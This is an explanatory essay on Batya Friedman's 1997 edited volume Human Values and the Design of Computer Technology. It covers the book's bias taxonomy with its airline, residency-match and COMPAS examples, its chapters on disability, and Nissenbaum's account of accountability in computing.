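# Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology (1997), edited by Batya Friedman

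## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology* collects seventeen chapters on how moral and social values get into computer systems and what their designers should do about it. Batya Friedman edited it while she taught computer science at Colby College in Maine. CSLI Publications, the press of Stanford University's Center for the Study of Language and Information, published it with Cambridge University Press in 1997. The book belongs to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. In this literature, "human values" are what people consider important in life, especially ethical matters such as fairness, privacy and autonomy.

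It is also the first book on value sensitive design. Friedman later described the aim of this approach, in the Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, as accounting for human values "in a principled and comprehensive manner throughout the design process". A team that adds a privacy setting only after customers complain is therefore not following the approach.

*Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology* (1997) is number 72 of the CSLI Lecture Notes and has xiv + 320 pages, according to its library record. Some booksellers' entries are misleading. For example, a Schweitzer listing gives an expected publication date of 15 November 2004, seven years after the book came out, and combines chapters 9 and 10 into one. CSLI's own list includes all seventeen chapters.

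### The thesis and its two problems

According to the publisher's description of *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, Friedman argues that "system designers necessarily impart social and moral values". She says that people who build computer systems nevertheless concentrate on making machines work reliably, efficiently and correctly, and rarely think about human values. She rejects two beliefs used to excuse this: that technology is value-neutral, so that good and bad lie only in how people use it, and that questions of value belong to social scientists, philosophers and policy makers.

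One chapter draws on a project in which Ben Shneiderman and Anne Rose, of the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, were helping the state's Department of Juvenile Justice replace its information system, which about 600 workers used to process 50,000 case referrals a year. In *Social Impact Statements* (1995), the technical-report version of their chapter, Shneiderman and Rose observed that the records focused on bad behaviour. They asked whether getting a job or staying off drugs should have equal space, and whether a case that ended in a finding of not guilty should stay on a youth's record. Somebody has to settle such questions before the database can exist, and a programmer who copies the old system's fields settles them without noticing.

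The Maryland case supports the word "necessarily" only in the sense that designers cannot avoid choices that help some people and hurt others. Those choices need not reflect the designer's personal values, since they may come from a manager, a statute or a habit that nobody examined.

If the choices are unavoidable, two problems follow, both raised in the publisher's description. The first is how to choose between values when people disagree about them. Its examples of controversial values are freedom of speech, property rights, accountability, privacy and autonomy, and these conflict even in ordinary software. Shneiderman and Rose describe how a log of who changed what makes staff accountable but also puts them under surveillance. They compromised by logging the changes and their times, and recording a user's identity only for critical operations such as deleting a record. That seems sensible,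 but it is a judgement about one system and gives no general rule for ranking privacy against accountability.

The second problem is that most designers work for companies that must earn revenue, and a designer who sees a moral problem may have neither the time nor the authority to fix it. A theory of the right values would be of little use to such a person without some account of how to persuade a company to fund work on them. The book pays more attention to the workplace than much philosophical writing on technology does, and most of its last part concerns decisions inside organisations.

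### Where the argument came from

By the mid-1990s, banks, airlines, police departments and tax authorities depended on computers, and people had worried about the consequences for decades. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning trace this worry to the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener, who argued in the 1950s that technology could help create a more just society, but only if people took control of it. In 1972, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that the individual computer scientist "can and must decide" what computers would do to society.

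Computer ethics, the study of moral questions that computing raises, had by then become a university subject. Friedman and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd edited a collection of syllabi for such courses in 1990. Two years later she and the psychologist Peter Kahn published a paper on human agency and responsible computing. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the roots of that approach to this paper. Friedman and Kahn analysed what agency is in people and in machines, drew consequences for system design, and called for empirical study of how people reason about such matters. Friedman was well placed to do such research because her first degree was in computer science and mathematics and her doctorate, from Berkeley's School of Education, was in the learning sciences.

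The philosophical claim that technology is not neutral owes most to the political theorist Langdon Winner. His essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" appeared in 1980 and became a chapter of Winner (1986), *The Whale and the Reactor*. Winner distinguished two ways a thing can be political. First, the design of a device can settle a dispute within a community. His famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered to keep buses, and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them, from reaching the beaches. Second, a technology can require a particular political arrangement to work at all, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

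The bridge story has not held up well; the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged it in 1999. But Winner's argument does not depend on anyone intending harm. He also pointed to buildings and vehicles that shut out disabled people, mostly because the designers had never thought about such users. These cases matter most for Friedman's book because they show that a system can do moral harm nobody intended.

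Winner mostly examined existing things, while Friedman and her contributors wanted to intervene earlier. The philosopher Philip Brey (2009) accordingly places value sensitive design within computer science rather than ethics, as an approach that borrows the idea of embedded values for use in design.

Before the book, Friedman ran two workshops at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction, with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Princeton's University Center for Human Values. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1995) invited up to fifteen researchers, designers and teachers to spend a day at the first workshop, in May 1995, finding where bias arises in computer systems and practising how to remove it from a design. They defined bias as systematic and unfair discrimination by a computer system. Their example was a computerised voting system whose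 interface leads less educated voters to spoil their ballots more often than others do. John Thomas, who wrote the book's chapter on universal access, co-authored the workshop's report.

The second workshop, in 1996, was about user autonomy. *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) defined this as the capability to act on one's own decisions, reasons and goals. It opened with the story of a colleague who discovered, after his first video conference, that neither his new camera nor his microphone had an off switch. Friedman and Nissenbaum again wanted participants to leave with something usable, this time principles for protecting autonomy in future systems.

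The book puts into practice what Friedman called "value-sensitive design." She introduced the term in late 1996, when the book was in press, in an article of that title in *interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The article cites four of the book's chapters individually. Two of them, John Tang's on a hardware switch and Thomas's on a communications company, are the ones in which a designer's employer is most plainly part of the problem.

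### Three parts and twenty-nine contributors

The book's twenty-nine contributors were deliberately drawn from different fields, apparently on the view that questions of value belong to neither philosophers nor engineers alone. Nissenbaum and John Perry were philosophers. Friedman, Winograd and Shneiderman were computer scientists. The social scientists included the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the social psychologist Sara Kiesler and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to media. Tang, Thomas and the interface designer Brenda Laurel had worked in the industry.

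Part I, "Conceptualizing Human Values in Design", has seven chapters and supplies most of the book's concepts. Friedman and Nissenbaum set out their framework for bias. Nissenbaum also writes on accountability, which requires identifiable people to answer for the harm a system does. Perry and three colleagues write on disability. Suchman and Winograd dispute whether software that sorts office conversation into categories is a means of control, and Thomas Malone comments on their debate. Suchman's title, "Do Categories Have Politics?", plainly alludes to Winner.

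In the last paper of this part, Shneiderman and Rose propose that designers write a social impact statement before an organisation builds a system, early enough to change the schedule, requirements and budget. The statement, modelled on the environmental impact statement, would name the people the system affects, both those who use it (direct stakeholders) and those who don't (indirect stakeholders). In Maryland, case managers were direct stakeholders, and the youths, their families and their victims were indirect ones. A review panel would hold public hearings, ask for changes and later enforce the designers' promises.

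This is a decent start on the problem of contested values because it gives the affected people a hearing, though it leaves the ranking of values to the panel. It is much weaker on the problem of the company. Shneiderman and Rose would apply the procedure to government agencies and regulated industries but make it optional for other private firms. Even their own example fell short of the model. They proposed that state legislative bodies review state agencies, but in Maryland the department's own executives were to review the designs and enforce them. For two employees with impaired vision and impaired motor control, the team would look into other input devices "time permitting". Shneiderman had first proposed the idea in 1990. According to *A History of Social Impact Analysis*, on the website ComputingCases.org, it became a teaching tool in courses on systems design and computer ethics.

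Part II, "Computers as Persons? Implications for Design", turns to psychology in six chapters. Nass and colleagues review research on people who treat computers as social actors. Two chapters by teams that include Kiesler and the organisational researcher Lee Sproull cover interfaces with faces and social interaction more generally. Laurel defends interface agents with character. Friedman and Lynette Millett examine whether people regard computers as moral agents, capable of acting in ways for which others can hold them morally responsible. Friedman and Kahn explain why designers should not encourage people to see computers this way. These chapters connect fairly directly with the book's thesis. If people respond socially to a machine, giving it a face or a personality may alter whom they trust and whom they blame, so the choice is moral as well as commercial.

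Part III, "Practicing Value-Sensitive Design", is the shortest, with four chapters. Tang follows one design decision about a microphone switch. Thomas describes an attempt to move a company towards universal access, the goal of making technology usable by people of all abilities and circumstances. Philip Agre and Christine Mailloux examine privacy in road systems that could track vehicles.

The remaining chapter in this part, Harry Hochheiser's "Workplace Database Systems", covers the difficulties of collecting and presenting data. It opens Part III, which marks it as a study of practice. The Maryland team also had to collect and present data when it decided what to record about a youth and who should see it.

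### New chapters and reprints

CSLI describes roughly half of the chapters as new and the rest as reprints of pivotal recent articles. Ten of the seventeen had appeared elsewhere under the same or nearly the same title, counting Shneiderman and Rose's chapter, which they wrote for both a conference and the book.

| Chapter | Contributors | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bias in Computer Systems | Friedman, Nissenbaum | *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, 1996 |
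| 2. Accountability in a Computerized Society | Nissenbaum | *Science and Engineering Ethics*, 1996 |
| 4. Do Categories Have Politics? | Suchman | *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, 1994 |
| 5. Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination | Winograd | the same journal, 1994 |
| 6. Commentary on Suchman and Winograd | Malone | the same journal, soon afterwards |
| 7. Social Impact Statements | Shneiderman, Rose | technical report, 1995; symposium on Computers and the Quality of Life, 1996 |
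| 9. When the Interface Is a Face | Sproull and colleagues | *Human-Computer Interaction*, 1996 |
| 12. Interface Agents: Metaphors with Character | Laurel | *The Art of Human-Computer Interface Design*, 1990 |
| 13. Human Agency and Responsible Computing | Friedman, Kahn | *Journal of Systems and Software*, 1992 |
| 17. Social Choice about Privacy | Agre, Mailloux | *Information Technology & People*, 1994 |

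Nissenbaum's chapter follows her 1994 article on accountability, "Computing and Accountability", in *Communications of the ACM*. Friedman and Millett's chapter 11, which is not in the table, grew out of a two-page paper at CHI in 1995. The privacy chapter, *Social Choice about Privacy*, can be confusing to search for because the journal version is by Agre and Harbs (1994), while the book lists it under Agre and Mailloux (1997).

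Three of the four chapters in Part III are new, but only one of the seven in Part I is: the chapter on disability by Perry and colleagues. The book's accounts of designers at work were therefore mostly new, but most of its concepts had already been published, several of them in peer-reviewed journals.

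## How can a computer system be unfair, and whom can it exclude?

"Bias in Computer Systems", the book's first chapter, uses "bias" to mean discrimination that is both systematic and unfair. Friedman and Nissenbaum note that the word often means only a slant, which can be unobjectionable, as when a shopper avoids damaged fruit. They consider discrimination unfair when a system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. By this definition, a lending program is biased if it marks down applicants with ethnic surnames, but not if it advises the lender to refuse people who regularly fail to pay their bills.

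A computer system can treat someone unfairly without being biased. Suppose a random glitch corrupts the credit record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname. The system has treated the applicant unfairly, but it is unreliable rather than biased, because the next glitch is no more likely to affect someone of the same ethnicity than anyone else.

A systematic error alone also does not make a computer system biased. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles used an internal clock to predict the position of incoming Scuds, and the predictions got worse the longer the system ran. Friedman and Nissenbaum trace the deaths of at least 28 Americans in Dhahran to this error, but they do not count it as bias because it did not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage relative to others.

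An auditor usually sees only a set of outcomes, so it can be hard to tell a random glitch from a systematic pattern. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard measures often indicate unfairness in small groups when the gap is mostly noise, and miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adjusts to the size of the group and allows for cases with too little data to decide.

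### Three sources of bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems from fields including banking, education, medicine and law. They knew most of the systems only from published literature. They identified cases of bias, grouped them by source, and refined the groups by applying them to more cases. This is a reasonable way to identify kinds of bias, but it cannot show how common each kind is, especially since systems that nobody complained about were less likely to be written about.

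Their categories are preexisting, technical and emergent bias. The examples below are theirs, and several are hypothetical.

| Category | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Individuals who influence the design | A client writes personal racial prejudice into the specifications for loan software |
| Preexisting | Society and its institutions | Educational software appeals more to boys than to girls |
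| Technical | Limits of hardware or software | An organ-matching database favours patients who appear on the first screens |
| Technical | An algorithm that ignores its context | A scheduler ranks planes for take-off by the alphabetical order of their airlines |
| Technical | Faulty random numbers | A lottery for a scarce drug favours people near the end of the database |
| Technical | Turning human concepts into formal rules | A program advises defendants on plea bargains as if the law were unambiguous |
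| Emergent | New knowledge in society | A program for treating AIDS has no way to take in new discoveries |
| Emergent | Users with different expertise | A cash machine relies on written instructions where few people can read |
| Emergent | Users with different values | A mathematics game rewards competition among pupils whose culture prizes cooperation |

Preexisting bias usually exists before the system does, and it can enter the system without anyone intending it. Technical bias comes from technical constraints or from choices made in working with them. Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is finished, because knowledge or values have changed or because the actual users differ from the expected ones.

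One system can have all three kinds of bias. The British Nationality Act Program, a 1980s research project, turned a 1981 statute into logical rules. The Act treated the children of unmarried fathers less favourably, so the program did too. The program also gave definite answers to questions on which lawyers might disagree. If people without training in immigration law came to rely on it, they would be less able than the expected users to notice what an answer left out.

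### Airline reservations

The chapter's best-known case is a pair of systems that travel agents used to find and book flights, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. In the 1980s most other airlines complained about them to the antitrust division of the US Justice Department.

Both systems favoured journeys that stayed with one airline. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a traveller who flies from Phoenix to New York with American and then on to London. The traveller has to change planes in New York whichever airline flies the second leg, but the systems would rank a British airline's flight to London below American's, all else being equal. A foreign airline with few or no routes inside the United States could seldom offer the whole journey, so this preference repeatedly put it at a disadvantage.

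The small display made this much worse. It showed only two to five flights at a time, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. If a screen held three flights, a drop of just one place, from third to fourth, took a flight off that first screen. The ranking rule and the small display together did more damage than either would have done alone.

The same rule can involve different kinds of bias, depending on its history. If an airline adopts it to hurt competitors, the bias is preexisting, and the limited screen adds technical bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum also imagine a reservation system built only for domestic airlines. The preference would disadvantage nobody unfairly until the owners added international carriers, which would create emergent bias.

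### The medical residency match

The National Resident Matching Program assigns American medical graduates to hospital training programs. Students and programs rank each other, and an algorithm matches them. Critics charged that the algorithm favoured the programs whenever the two sides' preferences conflicted.

An example with two students and two hospitals shows how a matching system can favor one side. Suppose Ana prefers City Hospital to Lake Hospital, and Ben prefers Lake to City. City prefers Ben, Lake prefers Ana, and each hospital has one place. If the hospitals make the offers, City chooses Ben and Lake chooses Ana, and both students accept because neither has a better offer. If the students apply instead, Ana applies to City and Ben to Lake, and each hospital accepts its only applicant.

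| Who proposes | Resulting match | Who gets their first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | City with Ben, Lake with Ana | Both hospitals, neither student |
| Students | City with Ana, Lake with Ben | Both students, neither hospital |

Both matches are "stable", meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Stability is therefore no reason to choose one match over the other, and whoever writes the algorithm has to decide whose preferences come first. Favoring the hospitals is most naturally classed as a preexisting bias, since employers had the stronger position before any computer was involved.

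The program's board asked Alvin Roth, an economist, and Elliott Peranson, of National Matching Services, to study the effects of switching to an algorithm in which applicants propose. In May 1997 it voted to make the switch, starting with the 1998 match. Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, reran the matches of 1987 and 1993 to 1996 with the new method. Fewer than one applicant in a thousand would have received a different place, or roughly twenty of the somewhat more than 20,000 applicants each year. Most of those twenty would have done better under the new algorithm. About 0.5% of residency programs would have been affected, and most of these would have done better under the old one.

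The effect is so small largely because applicants can attend only a limited number of interviews. In simulations with more than 10,000 applicants who each ranked 15 programs, Roth and Peranson again found that the choice of algorithm changed fewer than 0.1% of matches. In a market of about 100 places, where each applicant ranked ten programs, it changed about 2%. The example of Ana and Ben is correct but very misleading about the scale of the effect. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias has no minimum size, so the old algorithm could still count as biased, but their categories don't help decide how much effort a bias deserves.

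The match's treatment of married couples was a case of emergent bias. When the match began in the 1950s, few women studied medicine, and its designers made no proper allowance for two graduates who needed jobs near each other. As more couples took part, the algorithm put them at a disadvantage compared with single applicants. Friedman and Nissenbaum praise those who ran the match for later changing it. However, Roth and Peranson explain that letting couples submit linked requests removes two guarantees of a simple market: that a stable match always exists, and that when applicants propose, none of them can gain by misstating their preferences. In the real data, chances to gain this way were very rare.

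Rural hospitals also complained, because they filled fewer of their places than urban ones. Friedman and Nissenbaum do not consider this bias, because the pattern reflects what students and hospitals want. They think it reasonable for the choices of employers and employees to determine who works where. Their view has some mathematical support. In a simple market, the same positions stay empty in every stable match, so letting the other side propose would not have filled the rural posts.

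### What designers should do

To address preexisting bias, Friedman and Nissenbaum ask designers to learn about prejudices in the field a system will serve and to raise them early, while negotiating the specifications with the client. To avoid technical bias, designers need to consider how an algorithm will work among people and institutions as well as inside the machine. For emergent bias, the two recommend planning for a range of likely uses and testing with varied users. Designers who cannot plan for a use should say that the system does not suit it, and those responsible should act when circumstances change. Friedman and Nissenbaum also want freedom from bias to be a standard measure of a system's quality, alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

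This is sensible advice for a designer with a willing client. American Airlines had little reason to be willing, since Sabre's ranking helped it sell tickets. Much of the pressure came from outside, from rival airlines in the Sabre case and from groups such as the American Medical Student Association and Public Citizen's Health Research Group in the residency case.

### Who decides what is unfair?

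The main difficulty with the framework is that people must judge what is fair before they can use it to find any bias. The definition depends largely on what counts as "unreasonable or inappropriate grounds", and the three categories only describe where a bias came from.

Friedman and Nissenbaum largely accept this. In discussing the rural hospitals, they admit that bias is not always easy to distinguish from discrimination with a rational basis, and that reasonable people may disagree. They then give their own verdict and the reason for it. That is honest and lets critics challenge the reason directly, but it does not give two people who disagree a way to settle the matter. Friedman later took a firmer position on values in general. In the Public Sphere Project's account of value sensitive design, Friedman holds that values such as justice have moral standing whether or not a particular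 group upholds them. If so, a judgement of unfairness can be mistaken, but designers still need a way to find out which judgements are.

In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) recount a dispute over the fairness of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that the program overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was about equally accurate for both groups.

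Both sides can be right. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 defendants. In the first, 50 people will reoffend, and the program flags 50 people as dangerous, 40 of them correctly. In the second, 20 will reoffend, and the program flags 20, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct and the program flags 80% of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Better programming cannot remove every such gap as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters in a courtroom, and the taxonomy offers no way to make that choice.

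Statistical methods still require someone to judge what is fair. Ferrara offers a test of whether a ranking depends on, say, gender once the auditor has allowed for relevant features such as education, but the auditor must first decide that education is a legitimate reason for ranking one person above another.

### The taxonomy in machine learning

Friedman and Nissenbaum mostly had in mind rules that people wrote by hand. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and researchers now often count prejudice in the training data as preexisting bias, as *From Bias to Accountability* (2025) does for AI that works with geographic data. Even accurate data can contain this bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants, using ten years of its own hiring records, which accurately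 reflected an unjust pattern.

The other categories took more adapting. In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) divide technical bias in machine learning by the developers' choices that produce it: how to measure things, which features and type of model to use, what to count as the outcome, and which errors to minimise. For instance, a developer who uses arrest records to stand for crime builds police behaviour into what the model predicts. They attribute emergent bias to feedback. If a program sends more police to a neighbourhood, they record more crime there, and the new records lead the program to send still more police, whatever the true crime rate. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal makes a similar point in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), writing that emergent bias "almost perfectly captures" the risks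 of machine learning.

Dobbe and colleagues complained that most work on fairness dealt only with preexisting bias in training data, and Simon and colleagues repeated the complaint two years later. More recent counts support it only in part. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that 64 of 95 papers dealt with bias in the model and 34 with bias in the data, so researchers have looked beyond the data. These categories do not match Friedman and Nissenbaum's, though, because bias in a model may be preexisting bias learned from data. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* likewise names data and model training as the most studied sources. The complaint now seems fairest when applied to emergent bias, which researchers can rarely observe without studying a system in use.

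Authors still use the original three categories. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) starts its survey of the field with them, and *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) uses them to frame a study of people who consult language models about their own symptoms. Many prefer a finer scheme for detailed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mainly follows one by Harini Suresh and John Guttag, which sorts bias by the stage of development where it arises. The example for the deployment stage is a fingerprint check, designed in controlled conditions, that failed labourers with worn fingertips at Indian ration shops. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have recognised this as a mismatch between a system and its users.

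Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that the original categories are too coarse. The Street Bump app used drivers' smartphones to detect potholes and report them to a central system for allocating repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more potholes. Stinson asks whether this is preexisting bias, because wealth was already unequal; technical bias, because the app needed certain phones; or emergent bias, because the designers misjudged who would use it. Friedman and Nissenbaum could answer that it is all three, as with Sabre, but the city would still not know what to fix. Stinson proposes separating where a bias lies in a system from who is responsible for it, which is useful because well-meaning people can build a biased model.

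Stinson also describes a real case similar to the imaginary take-off schedule. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The harm came from using a harmless-looking rule to share out something scarce, not from an error in the data.

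Other researchers have given less attention to the definition than to the categories. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 155 gave no working definition of it. Only 20 recommended ways to apply their findings in real systems.

Language models make the missing definition harder to supply. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that bias is always a departure from some standard. A law may provide that standard for a hiring program, but nothing provides one for a chatbot that discusses a novel. They would rather ask what position a model's answers reflect and who gave it that position. This is persuasive for open-ended conversation, but less so when someone uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants, because there is again a decision that can disadvantage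 someone.

### Disability and universal access

A system can also exclude people without making any decision about them. For example, some people cannot use the cash machine with long written instructions. John Perry, Elizabeth Macken, Neil Scott and Janice McKinley discuss this kind of exclusion in their chapter on disability.

According to its abstract, *Disability, Inability and Cyberspace* starts from the idea that everyone online depends on equipment to extend their senses and movements. A blind person, a quadriplegic person and a sighted employee who is travelling all need technology to read the latest government regulations or send instructions to distant colleagues. Because of this shared dependence, computer networks could reduce the differences between disabled and nondisabled people.

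Perry and Macken, two of the four, set out the underlying distinction in the abstract of a related conference paper, *Cyberspace and Abilities*. An "intrinsic" conception of disability ties a person's handicap closely to their body, while a "circumstantial" one stresses institutions and surroundings. On the circumstantial view, almost anyone can be disabled for a while. A driver who has to look away from the road to dial a phone has a "thirty-second" disability, and shyness can be a severe handicap in some jobs. Email helps shy people and people who speak slowly take part in decisions.

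Perry and Macken conclude that many disabled people need nonstandard input and output devices. Once people have these, they argue, their disabilities are irrelevant to how well they perform. This is convincing for someone who can do a job fully but cannot use a mouse, but much less so for someone who finds it hard to read or remember, since a different keyboard does not make a complicated form simpler.

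On the circumstantial view, designers can create handicaps as well as remove them. When graphical interfaces replaced text-based ones, many blind people lost access to programs they had been using with speech software, though their sight had not changed. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, they had become users whom the new design did not account for.

Special devices help one person at a time, and somebody has to pay for them. Universal access, the subject of John Thomas's chapter "Steps toward Universal Access within a Communications Company", also covers a company's ordinary products. Friedman later listed the chapter among the applications of value sensitive design, but didn't describe Thomas's proposals or the obstacles to them. American communications companies had a new legal reason to take an interest in universal access, because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required them to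 make their equipment and services accessible to disabled people where this was "readily achievable", which the law defined as possible without much difficulty or expense.

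## Who controls a computer system, and who answers for what it does?

The Telecommunications Act at least specified who had to act, namely the companies that made the equipment and ran the services. When a computer system injures someone, deciding who should answer for it is often much harder. Nissenbaum's chapter, "Accountability in a Computerized Society", explains why.

### Four barriers to accountability

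In her 1994 article, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), Nissenbaum uses the ordinary idea that people are to blame for a harm if they helped cause it and either meant it or took too little care. Four features of computing make such people hard to identify.

One barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands", which Nissenbaum illustrates with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. Earlier models had mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses, but the designers of the Therac-25 left safety largely to software. They also reused code from the earlier machines, where the interlocks had hidden its faults. Because those machines had caused no similar injuries, the designers thought the code was sound. Poor testing, a faulty microswitch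 and obscure error messages also contributed to the overdoses.

The technicians who pressed the buttons were closest to the harm. One reportedly told a patient who was crying out in pain that the machine could not have burned him. But the machine did little to help technicians recognise danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), one operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. The engineers and managers made more serious mistakes, but none of them alone caused the overdoses.

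Nissenbaum relies on an investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, but objects that they called the overdoses "accidents" and declined to criticise the manufacturer. She thinks their evidence of poor engineering and a slow response was an excellent start on assigning blame.

Bugs are another barrier to accountability. Programmers generally accept that any large program contains some, so it can seem unreasonable to blame anyone for them. Nissenbaum contrasts the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed although its builders had followed the best knowledge of the day, with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched despite known limitations in its O-rings. If people treat every bug as blameless, like the bridge collapse, they will also excuse bugs that result from ignoring known problems, as the *Challenger* disaster did.

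People also blame the computer itself, because computers now do jobs that people used to do and answer for, such as deciding on loans. Nissenbaum wants organisations to name a person who will answer for such decisions, without waiting for philosophers to settle whether computers really think.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies demanded strong property rights while their licences denied responsibility for defects. Apple's licence stated that buyers assumed "the entire risk" as to quality and performance. A dog owner cannot disclaim responsibility in this way if the dog escapes and bites a passer-by.

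Nissenbaum first proposes keeping accountability separate from the duty to pay compensation. Several parties can split a payment, but each person at fault is fully accountable. She also wants the profession to adopt a standard of care, including simpler designs, independent audits and good documentation, so that investigators can distinguish negligence from bad luck. Finally, she recommends strict liability for defective consumer software and software with a large effect on society. Under strict liability, a producer must pay for harm even if nobody proves negligence.

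The standard of care seems the most useful of these for assigning blame. Nissenbaum says that if such guidelines had been known when the Therac-25 was built, one could have concluded that its developers were negligent. Without the guidelines, it is somewhat unclear how to judge them, although removing the interlocks and trusting old code looks careless by any standard. Strict liability would help victims and give companies a reason to take care. But it fits awkwardly with her first remedy, since a company could pay compensation without anyone finding out who was at fault.

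These barriers still exist. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, revisited them for machine learning, where it is even easier to blame bugs because a model can give a harmful answer when its code contains no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as a recent case of many hands, whose causes included design errors, poor training and organisational culture.

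### Blaming the machine

*It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), the short paper on which their chapter is based, reports a study of whether people who blame a computer mean it. Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates for an hour and a half each. They described one computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another that rejects a qualified job applicant. They also varied the human's role: nobody was involved, someone with little authority or expertise ran the system, or an expert oversaw it.

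Most students (79%) thought computers could make decisions, and 45% thought they could have intentions; 83% attributed at least one of these abilities to computers. About 21% consistently held the computer morally responsible for the error, and the human's role made no significant difference.

These results are less dramatic than they sound. Every student who thought computers made decisions also said those decisions differed from human ones. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons cited its part in the events leading to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons cited a failure to perform as well as one could reasonably expect. In Nissenbaum's terms, the students mostly treated the computer as a cause of the harm, without finding it at fault. Some may have meant little more than that it had malfunctioned.

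The sample was also very small. The six students were 21% of the 29 interviewed, and even if the 29 had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 38%. But they all came from one Californian university, and Friedman and Millett interviewed only men because so few women were taking the degree. The two researchers found it telling that even people who understood computers sometimes blamed the machines, but they had no non-specialists for comparison. The study is better evidence that such blame occurs than of how common it is.

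Friedman and Kahn argue that blaming a computer is a mistake. In their 1992 paper, which Weckert also reprints, they imagine a boulder that falls and kills a hiker. If the ground shifted, nobody is to blame. If someone pushed the boulder, wanting to kill the hiker and knowing that it would, that person is. The difference is intentionality, by which they mean at least the capacity for beliefs, desires, understanding, intentions and choice. Their argument has three premises:

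1. Nothing can be a moral agent without intentionality.
2. People have intentionality, and it really affects what they do.
3. Computers, as anyone could conceive of them at the time, cannot have it.

Someone might reject the second premise by saying that beliefs and choices are by-products with no effect on behaviour. Friedman and Kahn admit they cannot disprove this claim but see no good reason to believe it. Nobody could live by it, since it would remove the difference between accidental and deliberate harm.

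Friedman and Kahn base the third premise on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rule book to match Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers look like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer also manipulates symbols without understanding them. This premise is the most disputed step. Friedman and Kahn think Searle has answered his critics well, but they do not go through the replies.

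According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in 2023, most philosophers still agree that current computers are not moral agents in the sense of being morally responsible. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents could be accountable without being responsible, as a dog is when its owner corrects it for damaging property. Deborah Johnson objected that treating machines as agents distracts from the people who build and use them. Her objection seems right for the cases in Friedman's book. Deleting a faulty program may prevent another overdose, but a patient's family would still not know who should have tested it.

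Friedman and Kahn's practical concern is that a system can weaken people's sense of their own responsibility, or lead them to see the machine as responsible. They cite an experiment in which J. P. Jenkins simulated a failure at a nuclear power plant. The operators had an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and had already learned its limits. They still expected it to "know" about failures in the cooling system without being told, though it could not detect them.

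People may also feel less responsible for decisions they delegate to a computer. APACHE was a computer model for deciding when to withdraw life support, though hospitals had not yet used it for this purpose. If it could switch off the equipment itself, doctors might distance themselves from the decision. Some of its researchers wanted it only to advise, but Friedman and Kahn thought this was risky too. If the model performed well for years, a doctor who rejected its advice might seem to be challenging the whole medical community, and the model would then be making the decision in practice.

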